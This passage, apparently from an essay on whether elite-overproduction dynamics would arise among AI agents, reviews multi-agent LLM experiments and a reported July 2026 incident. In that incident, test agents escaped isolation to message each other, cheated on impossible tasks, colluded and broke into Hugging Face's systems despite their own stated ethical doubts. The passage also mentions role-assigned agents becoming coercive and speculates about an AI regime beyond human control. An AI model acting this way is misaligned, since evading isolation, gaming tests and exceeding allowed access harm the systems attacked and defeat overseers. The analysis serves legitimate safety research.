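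Roles can also change how agents behave. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Campedelli and others in which merely assigning roles to agents, with no instructions on how to act, could lead to coercion or manipulation. If the result holds for newer models, a regime might create domineering officials just by telling some systems that they were in charge. (The agents may have been imitating the bosses and guards in their training data.)

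Other experiments suggest that different goals can reduce competition. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes an auction in which agents with different objectives specialized, and specialized more when they had more resources. A rich regime with varied tasks might therefore have less rivalry than a poor one. But the survey also describes a simulated market with a winner-takes-all effect, in which success brought further success.

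Agents also differ in whether they stop once they have enough. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents in a simulated landscape where they gathered energy, reproduced and could share with or attack each other. Once agents based on GPT-4.1-mini had plenty of energy and could not reproduce further, they stayed where they were, while agents based on GPT-4o kept exploring. A regime of agents that stop would have less trouble with subsystems that keep expanding, though exploring a map is not the same as seeking power.

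In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use up part of a fixed budget whenever they produce text, and they stop running when it is gone. The size of the underlying model persistently affected how efficiently agents used their budgets. Selection could act on this kind of difference even if no agent wanted to outlast the others.

All these results have a problem that older simulations did not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the agents in classic simulations followed rules written by hand and had no knowledge of the world, whereas language models bring a great deal of background knowledge. A model trained on accounts of Rome may start a power struggle because the simulation resembles those accounts. The same behavior could be just as dangerous if the model were actually governing, but a researcher could not tell whether scarcity had caused the struggle.

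A direct test of elite overproduction would vary the number of contenders per position and keep everything else the same. Much of what researchers would need already exists. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) uses a society of 18 agents, with two clans of six agents each and six agents outside both clans. *TerraLingua* (2026) has categories for logging when agents form or break coalitions and when they accept or challenge a leader. An experimenter could give such a society one powerful post, increase the number of agents whose tasks depended on it, and count the challenges to whoever held it. Running the experiment first with agents that had identical goals and then with agents that had different ones would show whether the number of agents mattered or only the number of different goals.

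### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation among AI agents happened outside a laboratory simulation, in July 2026, when OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of agents could attack software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. Over several days, about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

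*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three researchers relied heavily on other AI agents to read the records and warn that some errors probably remain.

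The agents had been told to solve their tasks in one particular way, but the test's designers estimated that this was impossible for 30 to 40 percent of tasks. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. In that respect they resembled exam candidates with no chance of passing, but they showed no sign of wanting a higher rank when they turned to forbidden methods. Most of those that joined the break-in apparently hoped to learn how the test was scored.

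However, the incident lacked the scarce positions that the theory of elite overproduction requires. One agent's success did not reduce another's chance of passing, so the agents had little reason to compete and good reason to share what they found. Some even ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the others. In their written reasoning, agents often spoke of helping their "peers" or the "collective". A researcher at OpenAI noted that they had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of this cooperation. If only ten agents could have passed, the agents might have kept their discoveries to themselves.

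They also organized themselves quickly. A few agents became coordinators and assigned work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received tasks traceable to one coordinator. The agents developed conventions for asking others to wait and for vetoing a plan, but these didn't always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead, and another complained that someone had changed shared files after it had asked everyone to wait. This friction looks more like poor coordination than a struggle over who should lead.

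About 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part in the break-in, many of them probably because they were not active at the right time. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the peak, over 90 percent quickly joined. Some had written that the action was outside their instructions or had raised ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators describe one that refused outright and another that vetoed a plan to contact a real person by email.

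Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of the same internal research model. Their similarity may help explain why so many made the same choice, although they were also reading the same messages and had similar tasks. An AI regime might therefore face a danger different from civil war. Subsystems built from one model might fight each other less, but if one found a reason to break the rules, most of the others might follow.

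Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down. The people who ran the test still controlled the computers, but they might not have that control over an AI regime.
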